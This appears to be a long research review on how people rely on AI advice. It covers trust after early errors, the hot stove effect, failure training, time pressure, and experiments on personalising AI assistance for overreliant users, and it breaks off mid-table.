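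Trust can also be slow to recover. PNNL (2025), a US national laboratory, describes an experiment in which people rated a language model after each answer to a trivia question. Their trust dropped immediately after an error and recovered far more slowly than their ratings of the answers' reliability. The researchers tried three ways of repairing trust, and none did better than the others. Some participants said they still distrusted the model despite its later accuracy.

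*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) reports the clearest null result on order, from a preregistered experiment whose analysis included 810 people. Participants saw 24 short records, each listing eight consecutive outcomes as successes or failures, and decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Depending on their group, they read that the records came from an AI predicting share prices, from people making the same predictions, or from rolls of dice. Many of the records were paired with another that listed the same results in reverse order.

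In the AI group, people were 56 percentage points more likely to count on the next prediction after a record of mostly successes than after one of mostly failures. Whether the successes came early or late made almost no difference. (In a more detailed analysis, expectations were slightly lower when the successes came late.) The same was true of people who thought the predictions were human.

So people seem able to give early and late results about equal weight when they can see the whole record. But Herold and colleagues showed these records as finished summaries, so participants never used the AI themselves or judged its later results while annoyed by its early failures. If order matters in real use, it is probably because of something that happens along the way, such as a user paying less attention to the AI or giving up on it.

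### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe how a bad start can lead people to avoid a source long afterward, even if they are neither stubborn nor careless. People who get bad results from a source stop consulting it, so they miss evidence that might have changed their minds. Denrell and March call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either.

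Suppose a user believes that an AI is right 80% of the time, about as firmly as if she had already seen it give four right answers and one wrong one. She adds each new answer to the count. If her estimate drops below 65%, she stops using the AI.

- If the AI's first two answers are wrong, her count is 4 right out of 7. Her estimate is 57%, and she leaves.
- If the same two errors come after eight right answers, her count is 12 right out of 15. Her estimate is still 80%, and she stays.

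If the user with the bad start had stayed for eight right answers, she would also have reached 12 out of 15. She gives early and late answers the same weight, so the order matters only because she leaves before she sees the right answers.

This needn't be rare. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, as she believed. There is about a 10% chance that it makes two errors in its first three answers, which would lead her to leave. Over a long period of use, the total chance that she leaves rises to about 20%, so around one in five such users would give up on an AI that was exactly as good as they expected.

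The opposite mistake, overestimating an AI, tends to correct itself, at least for users who notice errors. Someone who gets a lucky run from a bad AI keeps using it, sees it fail, and lowers her estimate. This asymmetry is central to Denrell and March's argument that people who learn from experience end up biased against options that looked worse at first than they really are.

Early errors reduce trust less when the user starts with a firmer belief about the AI's accuracy. If the user's 80% estimate had been as firm as one based on 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, two early errors would have lowered it only to 77%. Credible information about an AI's accuracy could therefore keep some users from giving up on it too soon, but it would also make them slower to give up on an AI that was less accurate than advertised.

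The hot stove effect doesn't arise when people see how rejected advice would have turned out. A user who ignores the AI but still sees its answers and the correct ones gets as much evidence as a user who follows it. Players in the rock-paper-scissors game had this information, so a lack of evidence can't explain why rejecting advice led them to reject more of it. Gill and colleagues suggest that players judged the algorithm more harshly than themselves. The algorithm's small advantage may also have mattered, because one round provides very little evidence about whether its advice is worth taking.

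Participants in the other order experiments also had to keep seeing the system's answers. Nourani and colleagues showed everyone all 40 labels, and participants in the legal experiment received advice on every case. Kahr and colleagues found that trust recovered quickly, as one would expect if people who have lost some trust continue to see good advice. Someone who can close the program after two bad answers might never regain that trust. These experiments therefore probably understate how long the effects of a bad start last when people are free to leave, although none of them tested that directly.

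The same user could instead keep relying on the AI because she never sees an error. Suppose she accepts every answer unchecked, gets no outcome feedback, and counts an answer as right unless something obviously goes wrong. After 20 answers, her count is 24 out of 25, so she believes the AI is right 96% of the time. She would believe this even if it had been right only 60% of the time. The novices in Nourani and colleagues' study were in much the same position. They looked at every label but couldn't tell which ones were wrong, so they overestimated the accuracy of a system that was wrong more than half the time.

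### Showing people failures on purpose

Researchers who study automation in control rooms have deliberately let trainees see the system fail. Hiding early errors from new users would make sense if those errors only drove people away.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people running a simulated process-control system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended how to deal with them. Some participants saw the aid fail during training. The researchers then measured how much of the information needed to verify a recommendation each participant looked at. This measures checking directly, which trust ratings and agreement rates cannot do. Later, the aid gave false recommendations, which showed whether participants would follow them.

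Participants who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more. But many people still checked too little, and some followed false advice, especially those who had checked least. There is much less evidence on whether the training stopped people from following false advice than on whether it increased checking. Researchers can measure checking every time the aid recommends something, but people can follow false advice only when the aid is wrong, which was rare, and there were only 24 participants.

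More checking also doesn't catch every error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish several ways people come to follow false advice. Some don't look at all the relevant information, some see that it contradicts the aid but discount it, and some look at the contradictory information without taking it in. Experiencing failures gives people a reason to look, so it should help most with incomplete checking. It's less clear that it would help people who look at the right information but don't notice the problem. In the same work, failures had a stronger effect on how people used the aid than periods of reliable operation did.

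The kind of failure trainees see probably matters too. A trainee who has seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis has reason to verify its diagnoses, but much less reason to wonder whether it has missed a fault, because a missed fault produces no diagnosis to verify.

A probe question also uses a deliberate AI error, but to measure reliance rather than to teach.

Some researchers later tried to teach people where an AI fails, as well as that it fails. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, chose a small set of examples to represent an AI's strengths and weaknesses. Crowd workers solved these examples with the AI's help and tried to write their own guidelines about when to rely on it. Those who drew the right lessons did better on later questions. This is encouraging, but these people may have been more careful or able to begin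 with, so some of their advantage may not have come from the teaching.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people how the AI performed on particular groups of cases instead of giving them exercises. Their 225 participants detected fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds. The descriptions could improve people's accuracy by helping them spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate. Older failure training gives people no particular reason to rely on the system more in any situation.

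The number of failures a trainee sees also matters, because she may take the training as a fair sample of the AI's work. In the earlier example, where each error wasted ten minutes and each check took one, checking wasn't worthwhile with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. If that AI erred on one in five training questions, she might decide to check everything, and would then lose about 55 minutes over 100 questions. The same training would help her if the AI were error-prone or its errors wasted more time. Telling her the real error rate along with the examples would reduce the risk of excessive checking.

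Nourani and colleagues suggest introducing AI systems in a similar way, by telling new users about the system's strengths and weaknesses and showing them both correct and incorrect outputs at the start. They add that someone needs to point out the errors to novices and explain them. They didn't test this, but it would deal with two of the problems above. Users would get a more representative first impression than from a few random answers, and people who can't recognise errors would at least learn what some of them look like.

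### Why the results differ

The experiments look less contradictory when set side by side.

| Experiment | Errors people saw | What the researchers measured | Effect of early errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nourani and colleagues | 21 in a row, without feedback | Trust and estimated accuracy | Lower trust among people who knew the subject, no clear effect on novices |
| Kahr and colleagues | Occasional errors over 14 cases | Trust and reliance | Both fell, then recovered |
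| Gill and colleagues | Errors as they happened, with feedback every round | Accepting or rejecting advice | Weak over 5 rounds, clearer over 20 |
| Freel and colleagues | One in 14 images | Trust at the end | Less harmful than a severe error at the end |
| Herold and colleagues | Failures in a written record | Expecting the next success | Almost none |
| Bahner and colleagues | Failures during training | Checking | More checking |

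An early error can't put people off the system or teach them to check it unless they notice it. This explains the novices' results in the insect experiment, and it may explain why the Berlin abstract reports no effect on behaviour. Pareek et al. (2024) point out that recovery has a similar limit, since better accuracy only rebuilds trust if users can tell that accuracy has improved. They may not be able to tell when the AI has more expertise in the subject than they do. People who know the subject are therefore more exposed to a bad first impression, but their knowledge also allows them to correct it.

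Differences in what the researchers measured explain more of the apparent conflict. A fall in trust is harmful if the user then ignores good advice, but it may be right if she starts to check the advice, and trust ratings can't be used to distinguish the two. One of Freel and colleagues' participants saw the AI get the first image wrong and all the others right, and concluded that humans should always check it for errors. That would look like a failure to forgive an early mistake on a trust scale, but it's a decision to check, which is quite sensible if a mistake could kill someone.

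Reliance measures that don't separate good advice from bad have a similar problem. When participants in the legal experiment relied less on advice after an early error, they may have been checking the advice more carefully or just giving it less weight.

The effect of an early error also depends on what people learn from it. Users who learn where the AI makes mistakes, and not just that it makes them, can check only those cases. In most of the order experiments, the errors had no pattern to learn, so participants could only become more or less trusting overall. Early errors in those experiments could therefore easily do harm but could teach participants little that was useful.

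On this evidence, early errors are most likely to improve checking when users can recognise them, can see what kind of case they occur in, and have to keep working with the system afterwards. Trainee operators almost always have to keep working with it. A person trying out a new AI tool at home often doesn't, and may abandon it after a couple of bad answers in the first few minutes. None of the studies here tests this comparison directly, however. Most of the experiments on the order of errors didn't record checking, and Bahner and colleagues didn't compare early failures with late ones. An experiment that varied the timing of errors, let people stop using the AI, and recorded what they looked at before accepting its advice could show how many users respond to early errors by checking more and how many stop using it.

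## Is overreliance a stable quality of the person? The 2024 time-pressure experiments

The experiments on early errors looked at how experience changes the way people use an AI. But some people may overrely more than others, whatever they see first. If so, a quick early measurement would be enough to decide what assistance each person should get. Swaroop and colleagues looked for such a difference in two time-pressure experiments with the alien task, which they presented at a conference in 2024.

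### The alien puzzles

Some of an alien's rules link its observed symptoms to an intermediate symptom, and others link symptoms to a medicine. One alien, for example, has thirst, vomiting, bloating, a migraine and brain fog. The red box recommends tranquilizers and gives low blood pressure as the reason. To check this, the participant has to find the rule that brain fog implies low blood pressure, and the rule that migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquilizers.

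So the recommended tranquilizers work, but vitamins also work, through a different intermediate symptom. Tranquilizers are better because they use four of the observed symptoms, while vitamins use three. A participant has to trace both treatments to find the best one. About half of the puzzles are harder and take more steps than this one, though they look much the same on screen.

The best medicine scores 1, a suboptimal one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. On this scale, the AI alone averages 0.70. Its first two recommendations are always the best medicine. Swaroop and colleagues arranged this to avoid early distrust, so their experiments can't show how people respond to early errors.

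Each participant got no advice, AI-before, AI-after or a random mixture of the three. Time pressure came from two timers, one counting down the shift and the other a suggested 60 seconds per alien. The second timer turned red at zero, but there was no penalty for running over. To take part, recruits had to solve three practice puzzles, and about a fifth failed. The results therefore leave out the people who found the task hardest, who may also be the most tempted to follow the AI.

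### Working fast after the timers had gone

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without timers. Swaroop and colleagues expected time pressure to increase overreliance on AI-before, but overreliance rose only from 51% to 56%, which was not statistically significant.

Carryover seems to be one reason. People who started without timers had a timed shift next, and they kept working at about that faster pace in the following untimed shift, unlike in their first. Everyone had worked with timers by the end of the second shift, so only about a quarter of the untimed shifts came from people who had not yet worked under time pressure.

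People also get faster with practice, so working quickly in the third shift is weak evidence by itself. The second experiment provides a rough check, as its 316 participants each worked one 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or without them.

| Condition | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
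| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI-before | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| AI-after | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

With AI-before, people who never saw a timer took 76 seconds per alien, while people in the untimed shifts of the first experiment took only 48. With timers, people took almost the same time in both experiments (41 and 39 seconds). Practice can't explain the untimed gap, because the untimed shifts in the first experiment were spread over the same 20 minutes. Knowing that a shift lasts only five minutes might make people hurry a little, but carryover from the timed shifts seems the more likely explanation.

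The carryover may have been mostly in speed, since people without any AI showed a similar gap (86 seconds, compared with 63 in the first experiment). Overreliance on AI-before was also 10 points higher in the first experiment's untimed shifts than among people who never saw a timer, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

People who started without timers gave up their slower way of working once the timers appeared, and then didn't go back to it, so this isn't evidence that first habits last. Once they had discovered the faster method, they had little reason to drop it, because participants were supposed to treat as many patients as they could. At the speeds in the table, someone using AI-before treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with timers and 16 without, and her average score is only slightly lower with timers.

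### What time pressure changed

Without timers, the three kinds of assistance didn't differ significantly in score, speed or overreliance. With timers, people were faster with AI-before than with AI-after or the mixture, and they overrelied on it more (p = 0.04 for each comparison). Overreliance on AI-before was 18 points higher with timers than without (p = 0.008).

This extra overreliance lowered scores surprisingly little. The AI's advice was bad on about 40% of questions, so an 18-percentage-point rise in overreliance means following bad advice on about 7 more questions in every 100, and a suboptimal medicine still earns half the points. By contrast, people without AI scored 15 points out of 100 lower under time pressure. There were only about 20 of them in each group, but people in a hurry seem to gain more from the AI even though they overrely on it more.

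*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar effect in pathology. The 28 participants gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). But the effect depends on the kind of time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had less time to reconsider their first answer usually relied on the AI less, probably because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it.

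### How well the first half predicts the second

To test whether overreliance is stable, Swaroop and colleagues split participants by overreliance rate into two equal groups, overreliers and not-overreliers. They then checked whether a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. It did in the first experiment (χ² = 16.28, 93 people) and in the second, both without timers (χ² = 19.6, 130 people) and with them (χ² = 16.1, 136 people). All three p-values were below 0.0001.

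Small p-values show that the groups are related but don't measure how closely. With two equal groups, these figures imply that about 70% of people stayed in the same group, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some of this switching must be noise. At 76 seconds per alien, a participant sees about eight aliens in ten minutes, perhaps three of them with bad advice. Someone who follows 60% of bad advice on average has about a 35% chance of following it no more than once in three tries, in which case she would probably not be classed as an overrelier. The 70% therefore probably understates how consistent people are.

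Not-overreliers scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while overreliers didn't beat both. This difference partly follows from how the groups were defined, because following bad advice lowers a person's score. But when Swaroop and colleagues grouped people by their behavior in the first half and compared their scores in the second, the pattern was nearly the same.

In the mixed condition under time pressure, overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles with AI-before and 70% with AI-after. Not-overreliers did about equally well with either. Each group had only about 20 people, but Swaroop and colleagues later used these data to design a different assistance policy for each group.

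### Personality predicts little

If overreliance is part of someone's character, personality measures might predict it. Before the second experiment, participants answered short questions about the Big Five personality traits, their performance under time pressure and their need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking hard). None of these significantly predicted who would overrely. With timers, the closest to significance was self-rated performance under pressure (p = 0.051). Without timers, the closest were neuroticism (p = 0.07) and need for cognition (p = 0.10).

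Seven measures tested in two groups make 14 tests, and one or two of them should reach p = 0.10 by chance alone, so three isn't much. (Swaroop and colleagues also report correlations, but these don't fit the p-values. A correlation of −0.31 among 138 people would have a p-value below 0.001, not 0.10.)

Later results differ on which traits are linked to overreliance. In the first experiment of their 2025 study, Swaroop and colleagues found that overreliers had lower need for cognition and lower openness. In the second, with 526 people, neither difference was significant, but overreliers were more agreeable, less neurotic and less willing to consider opposing opinions. *Adjust for Trust* notes that earlier studies found no link between reliance and a general tendency to trust.

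*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) reports that people were less likely to change their first answer to a question when they were surer of it. Each point of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, lowered the chance of a change by about half a percentage point, so someone 20 points less sure than usual would be about 10 percentage points more likely to change her answer, whatever her personality. More open people also relied less on advice, but this effect was much less clear (p = 0.035).

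The questionnaires in the alien experiments had only about two questions for most traits, so they could easily have missed a real relationship. A person might also have a lasting tendency to overrely that standard personality scales don't measure. The weak correlations are therefore a reason not to sort users by questionnaire, but only slight evidence that overreliance isn't a stable trait.

### The scarcity effect

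People may also rely more on advice that they see only sometimes. Noti and Chen (2022) called this the scarcity effect in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. Their participants predicted how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. In one group of 200 people, participants made their own prediction first, and then an algorithm gave its prediction on about a quarter of the cases, chosen at random. People who happened to get less advice tended to follow it more often (a correlation of −0.23).

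This correlation is hard to interpret because the algorithm gave no advice when its prediction matched the participant's. People whose predictions already tended to match the algorithm's therefore got less advice, and they may also have found the advice they did get easier to accept. In a separate group that got advice on every case, people followed it exactly only 31% of the time, compared with 68% in the random group. However, Noti and Chen acknowledge that they also presented the advice differently in the two groups, and that their design can't isolate the cause.

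Swaroop and colleagues tested for the same effect by comparing AI-before questions in the mixed condition, where they were about a third of the total, with those in the condition where every question was AI-before. People overrelied more in the mixed condition when there were no timers (p = 0.001), but not when there were. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that time pressure had already raised overreliance and that scarcity added nothing to it.

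Swaroop and colleagues also found no scarcity effect for AI-after, whereas Noti and Chen did find one with participants who had also given their own prediction first. Predicting a defendant's risk takes about ten seconds, while an alien puzzle takes most of a minute. Swaroop and colleagues think people trust their own answer more after putting in that much work.

The effect in the alien task may have come from the contrast between kinds of questions rather than from the scarcity of advice. Participants in the mixed condition still saw advice on about two thirds of their questions. Without timers, they spent 60 seconds on AI-before questions and 95 on AI-after ones, while people who got only one kind of assistance spent 76 and 79. Perhaps the mixed group treated the AI-before questions as a chance to rest between harder ones. If so, showing advice less often wouldn't necessarily produce the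 effect.

A newer experiment suggests that withholding advice affects different people differently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions. The AI advised some people on all eight and withheld advice from the rest on two. The researchers then compared how often people accepted its advice on the last two decisions, where everyone got it.

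Among the roughly 25% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was 53% if the AI had withheld some advice and 38% if it hadn't. Among everyone else, it was 68% and 73%, a difference that wasn't significant. Across all participants, the two differences nearly cancel out, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people in general value advice more when it is scarce. Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement, and that they get a break when the AI withholds it.

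A difference in the advice complicates this comparison. In cases where one group got no advice, the other got a recommendation to choose a particular good option, even if the participant had already chosen an equally good one. That might have annoyed confident people enough to make them accept less advice later.

### A trait, or a strategy that people keep?

Participants could have behaved consistently across the two halves of the second experiment without having an underlying trait, though Swaroop and colleagues took the half-to-half result as evidence of one. Almost nothing changed between the halves, since participants had the same task, AI and assistance policy throughout and received no feedback. If each participant had tossed a coin at the first alien to decide whether to check the AI or accept its answers, and then stuck with the result, the first half would have predicted the second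 almost perfectly without reflecting any lasting quality of the people.

One would also expect people to stick with an early strategy here, because those who accept advice unchecked and get no feedback rarely find out that it was wrong. Skill at the puzzles could also keep a person's reliance stable, because weak solvers gain more from following the AI.

One result from the first experiment suggests that overreliance is a strategy rather than a fixed trait. When a participant's first shift had timers, her overreliance in that shift predicted her group over the other three shifts (p = 0.0063, 59 people). When the first shift had no timers, it showed no sign of predicting her group (p = 0.64, 41 people). Swaroop and colleagues read this as further evidence that time pressure changes behaviour. If they're right, some people must have changed groups when the timers arrived, which a fixed trait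 wouldn't predict. But the AI's first two recommendations were always good, so a first shift without timers probably included only one or two bad ones, which is very little to measure overreliance by. The difference between the two results could be chance.

In their 2025 study, Swaroop and colleagues suggest that overreliance may not be a stable trait, and that it could depend on the task, the form of assistance and how the person feels that day.

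Two comparisons would help settle this. The first is to bring the same people back a week later for a different task with a different AI. If 70% of them fell into the same group again, that would be good evidence of a trait, especially if the researchers had also measured how well each person performed without the AI. If only about half fell into the same group, the stability within a session probably came from a strategy or from skill at that one task.

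The second is to randomly vary which assistance people get first, then give everyone the same kind. If overreliance were purely a trait, the groups should soon behave alike, because random assignment spreads overreliers evenly between them, but if people keep the strategy they learned first, the groups should stay different. Both could be partly true, and an experiment that measured each person's overreliance before varying the assistance could estimate how much the trait and the first-learned strategy each matter.

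## When the first assistance policy sets the strategy: the 2025 personalisation experiments

In their 2025 study, Swaroop and colleagues measured how much each person overrelied in the first few minutes of the alien task, then gave overreliers and not-overreliers different assistance to test whether this would improve their decisions. It did for overreliers, but the not-overreliers in the second experiment were unexpectedly slow with the policy meant for them. Looking for a reason, the researchers concluded that the assistance people see first affects which strategy they learn, and that they then keep using it. The experiments weren't designed to test that claim, so the evidence for it needs careful interpretation.

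In both experiments, participants worked for 20 minutes with timers on the screen. In Experiment 1, all 147 people got a random mixture of AI-before, AI-after and no advice for the first ten minutes. Swaroop and colleagues then split them into overreliers and not-overreliers, and randomly gave each person one of three policies for the remaining ten minutes:

- the personalised policy, designed for the person's own group
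- a mismatched policy, designed for the other group (Swaroop and colleagues call it "maladaptive")
- AI-before on every question.

Experiment 2 had 526 participants and switched them much sooner, after about six minutes on average. It also added a fourth policy, in which the random mixture continued to the end.

### Probe questions

A system can calculate someone's overreliance rate only if it has the correct answers to check its advice against, and outside an experiment it usually doesn't. To get around this, it can include a probe question whose answer it already has, deliberately recommend a wrong answer, and record whether the person follows it.

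Similar tricks are common elsewhere, such as catch trials, which use deliberate errors to keep people alert. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose deliberately making an AI worse for a while to see whether its users notice. Their definition of a drill also requires that the person be able to solve the problem better alone. This condition is useful because someone who follows bad advice on a problem she could never have solved loses little by it.

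In Experiment 1, every fourth alien was a probe, starting with the third. Each participant got one of four kinds of probe, which combined an easy or hard puzzle with AI advice shown before or after their first answer. Easy probes separated the two groups better than hard ones (p = 0.015). Swaroop and colleagues had predicted this, since even careful people rely on the AI when a puzzle is hard. They had also expected AI-before probes to work better than AI-after probes, but the difference was small and in the other direction. Perhaps giving up an answer you have just worked out is a clearer sign of overreliance than accepting the AI's answer before you have worked out your own.

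Two probe questions were enough to classify people with 92% accuracy. Adding their response times, their overall agreement with the AI or their personality scores didn't improve the accuracy. Experiment 2 therefore used two easy AI-after probes to classify everyone.

The 92% is weak evidence that the probes predict other behaviour, because Swaroop and colleagues checked the classification against each person's overreliance on all the bad advice in the first ten minutes, including the probes. At the pace people worked, that was probably about three probes and two or three other questions. Only about 37 people saw each kind of probe, and the researchers don't mention testing the rule on anyone whose answers they hadn't used to fit it.

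The figure also describes the first ten minutes, but a personalised policy has to suit what the person does next. In the 2024 experiments, about 70% of people stayed in the same group from one half of the session to the other. If that was also true here, a classification that was 92% accurate for the first half would match people's groups in the second half only about 67% of the time.

### A policy for each group

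The personalised policy depends on the person's group, the difficulty of the puzzle and whether the AI's recommendation is wrong.

| Puzzle | AI's recommendation | Overreliers get | Not-overreliers get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Best or second-best | AI-before | AI-after |
| Hard | Best or second-best | AI-before | AI-before |
| Easy | Wrong | No advice | AI-before |
| Hard | Wrong | No advice | AI-before |

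Swaroop and colleagues worked this out from the mixed condition of their 2024 study. For each combination, they picked the form of assistance that gave the highest accuracy, or the fastest one if accuracy was similar. Where no form was clearly best, they simulated different policies by drawing repeatedly on each person's recorded scores.

The rationale for showing wrong advice to not-overreliers is that it can still save them time. By checking it, they trace part of the puzzle and rule out one medicine, whereas overreliers would just follow it.

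The policy needs perfect knowledge of when the AI is wrong, which no real system has. Swaroop and colleagues call this input the AI's uncertainty, but in the experiments they treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong. They acknowledge that a trained model may not estimate its uncertainty this well.

The way they chose the policy also matters for carryover. The 2024 data came from people who saw a random mixture of assistance throughout, and the simulation assumed that what a person had seen before did not change how useful each form of assistance was. If people learn different strategies from different assistance, the data show what works for people who have learned from a mixture, which may not be what works for people who haven't.

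### What personalising achieved

Swaroop and colleagues scored people relative to the AI, by taking each person's average score and subtracting the AI's. A score of +0.03 therefore means about 3 points more than the AI per 100 aliens. These are the results of Experiment 2 after the switch:

| Policy | Overreliers, score | Overreliers, seconds per alien | Not-overreliers, score | Not-overreliers, seconds per alien |
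| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised | +0.03 | 32.5 | +0.05 | 50.6 |
| Mismatched | −0.03 | 37.5 | +0.08 | 39.8 |
| AI-before | −0.03 | 31.0 | +0.09 | 43.5 |
| Random | −0.10 | 39.1 | +0.09 | 48.6 |

Participants as a whole were not significantly more accurate with the personalised policy than with the others. But overreliers did significantly better with it than with each of the other three (p = 0.006 or less). They did worst with the random policy, which withheld advice on a third of questions regardless of whether the advice was good.

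The personalised policy helped overreliers by hiding wrong advice. It differed from AI-before only on the fifth of questions where the AI was wrong, and it raised their average score by 0.06, or about 0.3 points for each recommendation it hid. A real system would also hide some good recommendations by mistake. In 2024, people without AI averaged 0.51 under time pressure, while good or second-best advice is worth 0.875 on average. If overreliers do about as well alone as everyone else, hiding one in five good recommendations would cancel the gain.

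The four policies didn't differ significantly in accuracy for not-overreliers. Swaroop and colleagues had predicted that the personalised policy would be at least as good as the others for this group, and they conclude that performance was similar. But the personalised policy scored lowest, and with standard errors of 0.02, its true accuracy could easily be several points below AI-before's.

The difference in speed was much clearer. Not-overreliers took 50.6 seconds per alien with the policy meant for them, and 39.8 with the one meant for overreliers (p = 0.0002). At those speeds, they would treat about 17 aliens with the first policy and about 21 with the second in the roughly 14 minutes after the switch.

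So the policy for overreliers seems to have been the better choice for both groups. If everyone had received it, the average score, weighted by group size, would have been about +0.06 at 36 or 37 seconds per alien, compared with +0.04 at 42.2 seconds under the personalised policies. Swaroop and colleagues don't make this comparison, and the difference in scores could be due to chance, but the time saved probably isn't. Their results strongly support hiding advice that the system knows is wrong, but give much weaker support for treating the two groups differently.

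The first experiment showed no sign of this problem: not-overreliers took about 42 seconds with both the personalised and the mismatched policy, and 46 with AI-before. This change between the experiments led Swaroop and colleagues to look for differences in strategy.

### Telling strategies apart by two kinds of bad advice

To infer people's strategies, Swaroop and colleagues looked separately at how they responded to second-best advice and to wrong advice.

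| Second-best advice | Wrong advice | Likely strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usually follows | Usually rejects | Checks that the recommended medicine works, then stops |
| Usually follows | Usually follows | Accepts advice unchecked |
| Usually rejects | Usually rejects | Ignores the advice and solves the puzzle |

This use of the design lets the researchers infer people's strategies without asking them or tracking what they look at. In the second half of Experiment 1, for example, not-overreliers followed 58% of the second-best advice and 22% of the wrong advice. Swaroop and colleagues take this to mean that these participants had learned to check the advice.

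This pattern may come from people checking the advice, but some people who never looked at it would produce a similar one. When the AI recommends a second-best medicine, two medicines work, so someone who solves the puzzle alone and stops at the first one that works would match the AI about half the time. They would match wrong advice only when they made the same mistake as the AI. The reported rates, 58% for second-best advice and 22% for wrong advice, are not very far from this.

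The opposite mistake is also possible. A very thorough participant might check the recommended medicine, find that it works, and still look for a better one. She would reject both kinds of bad advice and so appear to have ignored the AI.

The questions without advice could help with the first problem, because they show how often people choose the second-best medicine on their own. If not-overreliers choose it much more often when the AI recommends it, they must be using the advice. Swaroop and colleagues don't report this comparison, although the random policy produced the data for it.

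### Ten minutes of mixed assistance, or six

The carryover finding is about how often not-overreliers followed wrong advice in the last ten minutes of each experiment. In Experiment 1, after a full ten minutes of mixed assistance, they followed it 22% of the time. In Experiment 2, the rate was about the same (18%) for people whose random mixture continued to the end, but 41% for those who switched to the personalised policy after about six minutes.

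Swaroop and colleagues report that strategies were more varied after the early switch. Some people seemed to check the AI's advice, some accepted nearly all of it and some ignored it. Those who ignored it were much slower than the others, which raised the average time. People who switched early to AI-before also relied on the AI more, though the researchers give no separate figure for how these people responded to wrong advice.

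Swaroop and colleagues' explanation is that six minutes wasn't long enough for people to learn to check. People who switched at that point learned whatever strategy the new policy encouraged, while those who had ten minutes of mixed assistance had already learned to check and kept doing so. They think this applies mainly to not-overreliers, because overreliers engage less with the task. In both experiments, overreliers reported putting in less effort. They also reported feeling less free to choose, but one of the three questions about choice asked how strongly the AI had influenced them, so the measure partly overlaps with overreliance itself.

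A mixture could teach participants to check the AI's advice. They got no feedback, so they could learn about the AI's errors only from their own work, which they had to do first under AI-after. Questions without advice gave them practice in solving puzzles, which would make them better at checking.

The personalised policy for not-overreliers removed most of these lessons. It used AI-after only on easy puzzles where the recommendation was best or second-best, so whenever a participant already had an answer, the AI recommended something that worked. All the wrong advice came before she had done any work, when she would notice the error only if she chose to check. Under a policy meant for people who check the AI, participants could easily have learned that they didn't need to. Swaroop and colleagues don't discuss this, but it is probably the best argument for their explanation.

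These people had just seen the AI fail, which is awkward for the explanation. Swaroop and colleagues classified them as not-overreliers from their answers to two easy probes, so most of them had presumably worked out an answer, seen a wrong recommendation and rejected it, twice in six minutes, and had some reason to check the AI's advice. The two experiments also differed by only about four minutes of mixed assistance, or four or five aliens, which is a small difference to have nearly halved how often people followed wrong advice for the next ten minutes.

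The greater variety of strategies may be partly due to chance. In ten minutes, a not-overrelier with the personalised policy saw only two or three wrong recommendations. If everyone had the same 41% chance of following each one, then among people who saw two, 35% would follow neither, 48% would follow one and 17% would follow both. That would look like a mixture of people who check, waver and accept. With an 18% chance, 67% would follow neither and only 3% would follow both. Some of the extra spread therefore comes from the higher average rate of following wrong recommendations. But chance alone wouldn't make the people who ignored the AI so much slower, so there were probably some real differences in strategy too.

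### Why the mismatched policy suited careful people

Not-overreliers with the mismatched policy got no advice when the AI was wrong. The advice they saw was the best medicine about three quarters of the time and a second-best one otherwise. They would have scored 0.875 on those questions by accepting all of it, so they had little to gain from checking it.

Swaroop and colleagues think not-overreliers learned this and began to accept the advice. This group followed 61% of second-best recommendations, compared with 51% under the personalised policy, and worked much faster without losing accuracy.

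That could be right, but the difference between 61% and 51% could also be chance, and not-overreliers in Experiment 1 followed 58%. The participants may not have changed their strategy at all. Checking is quick when every recommendation works, because the participant only has to trace one medicine through the rules. When a recommendation is wrong, she also has to look for another medicine. A policy that hides wrong advice would therefore make a checker faster even if she went on checking as before.

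People's opinions of the AI are harder to explain without an effect of history. At the end, participants rated the AI's helpfulness on a five-point scale. In Experiment 2, not-overreliers rated it much more helpful with the mismatched policy (0.73) than with the personalised policy (−0.03). In Experiment 1, they rated it less helpful with the mismatched policy (−0.15) than with the personalised policy (0.24), though that difference was only marginal.

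The mismatched policy was the same in both experiments, yet its rating rose by almost 0.9 points between them. If people in Experiment 1 had learned to use wrong advice as a starting point, they may have missed having it when it disappeared. A more mundane explanation is that the ratings covered the whole session, and people in Experiment 1 had spent ten minutes rather than six with a less helpful mixture.

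### Earlier assistance or current assistance?

Two comparisons support the claim that the first policy sets the strategy, and each has a different weakness. This table shows how often not-overreliers followed wrong advice, grouped by what they had seen earlier and what they were seeing at the time.

| Assistance in the first ten minutes | Mixed in the last ten minutes | Personalised in the last ten minutes |
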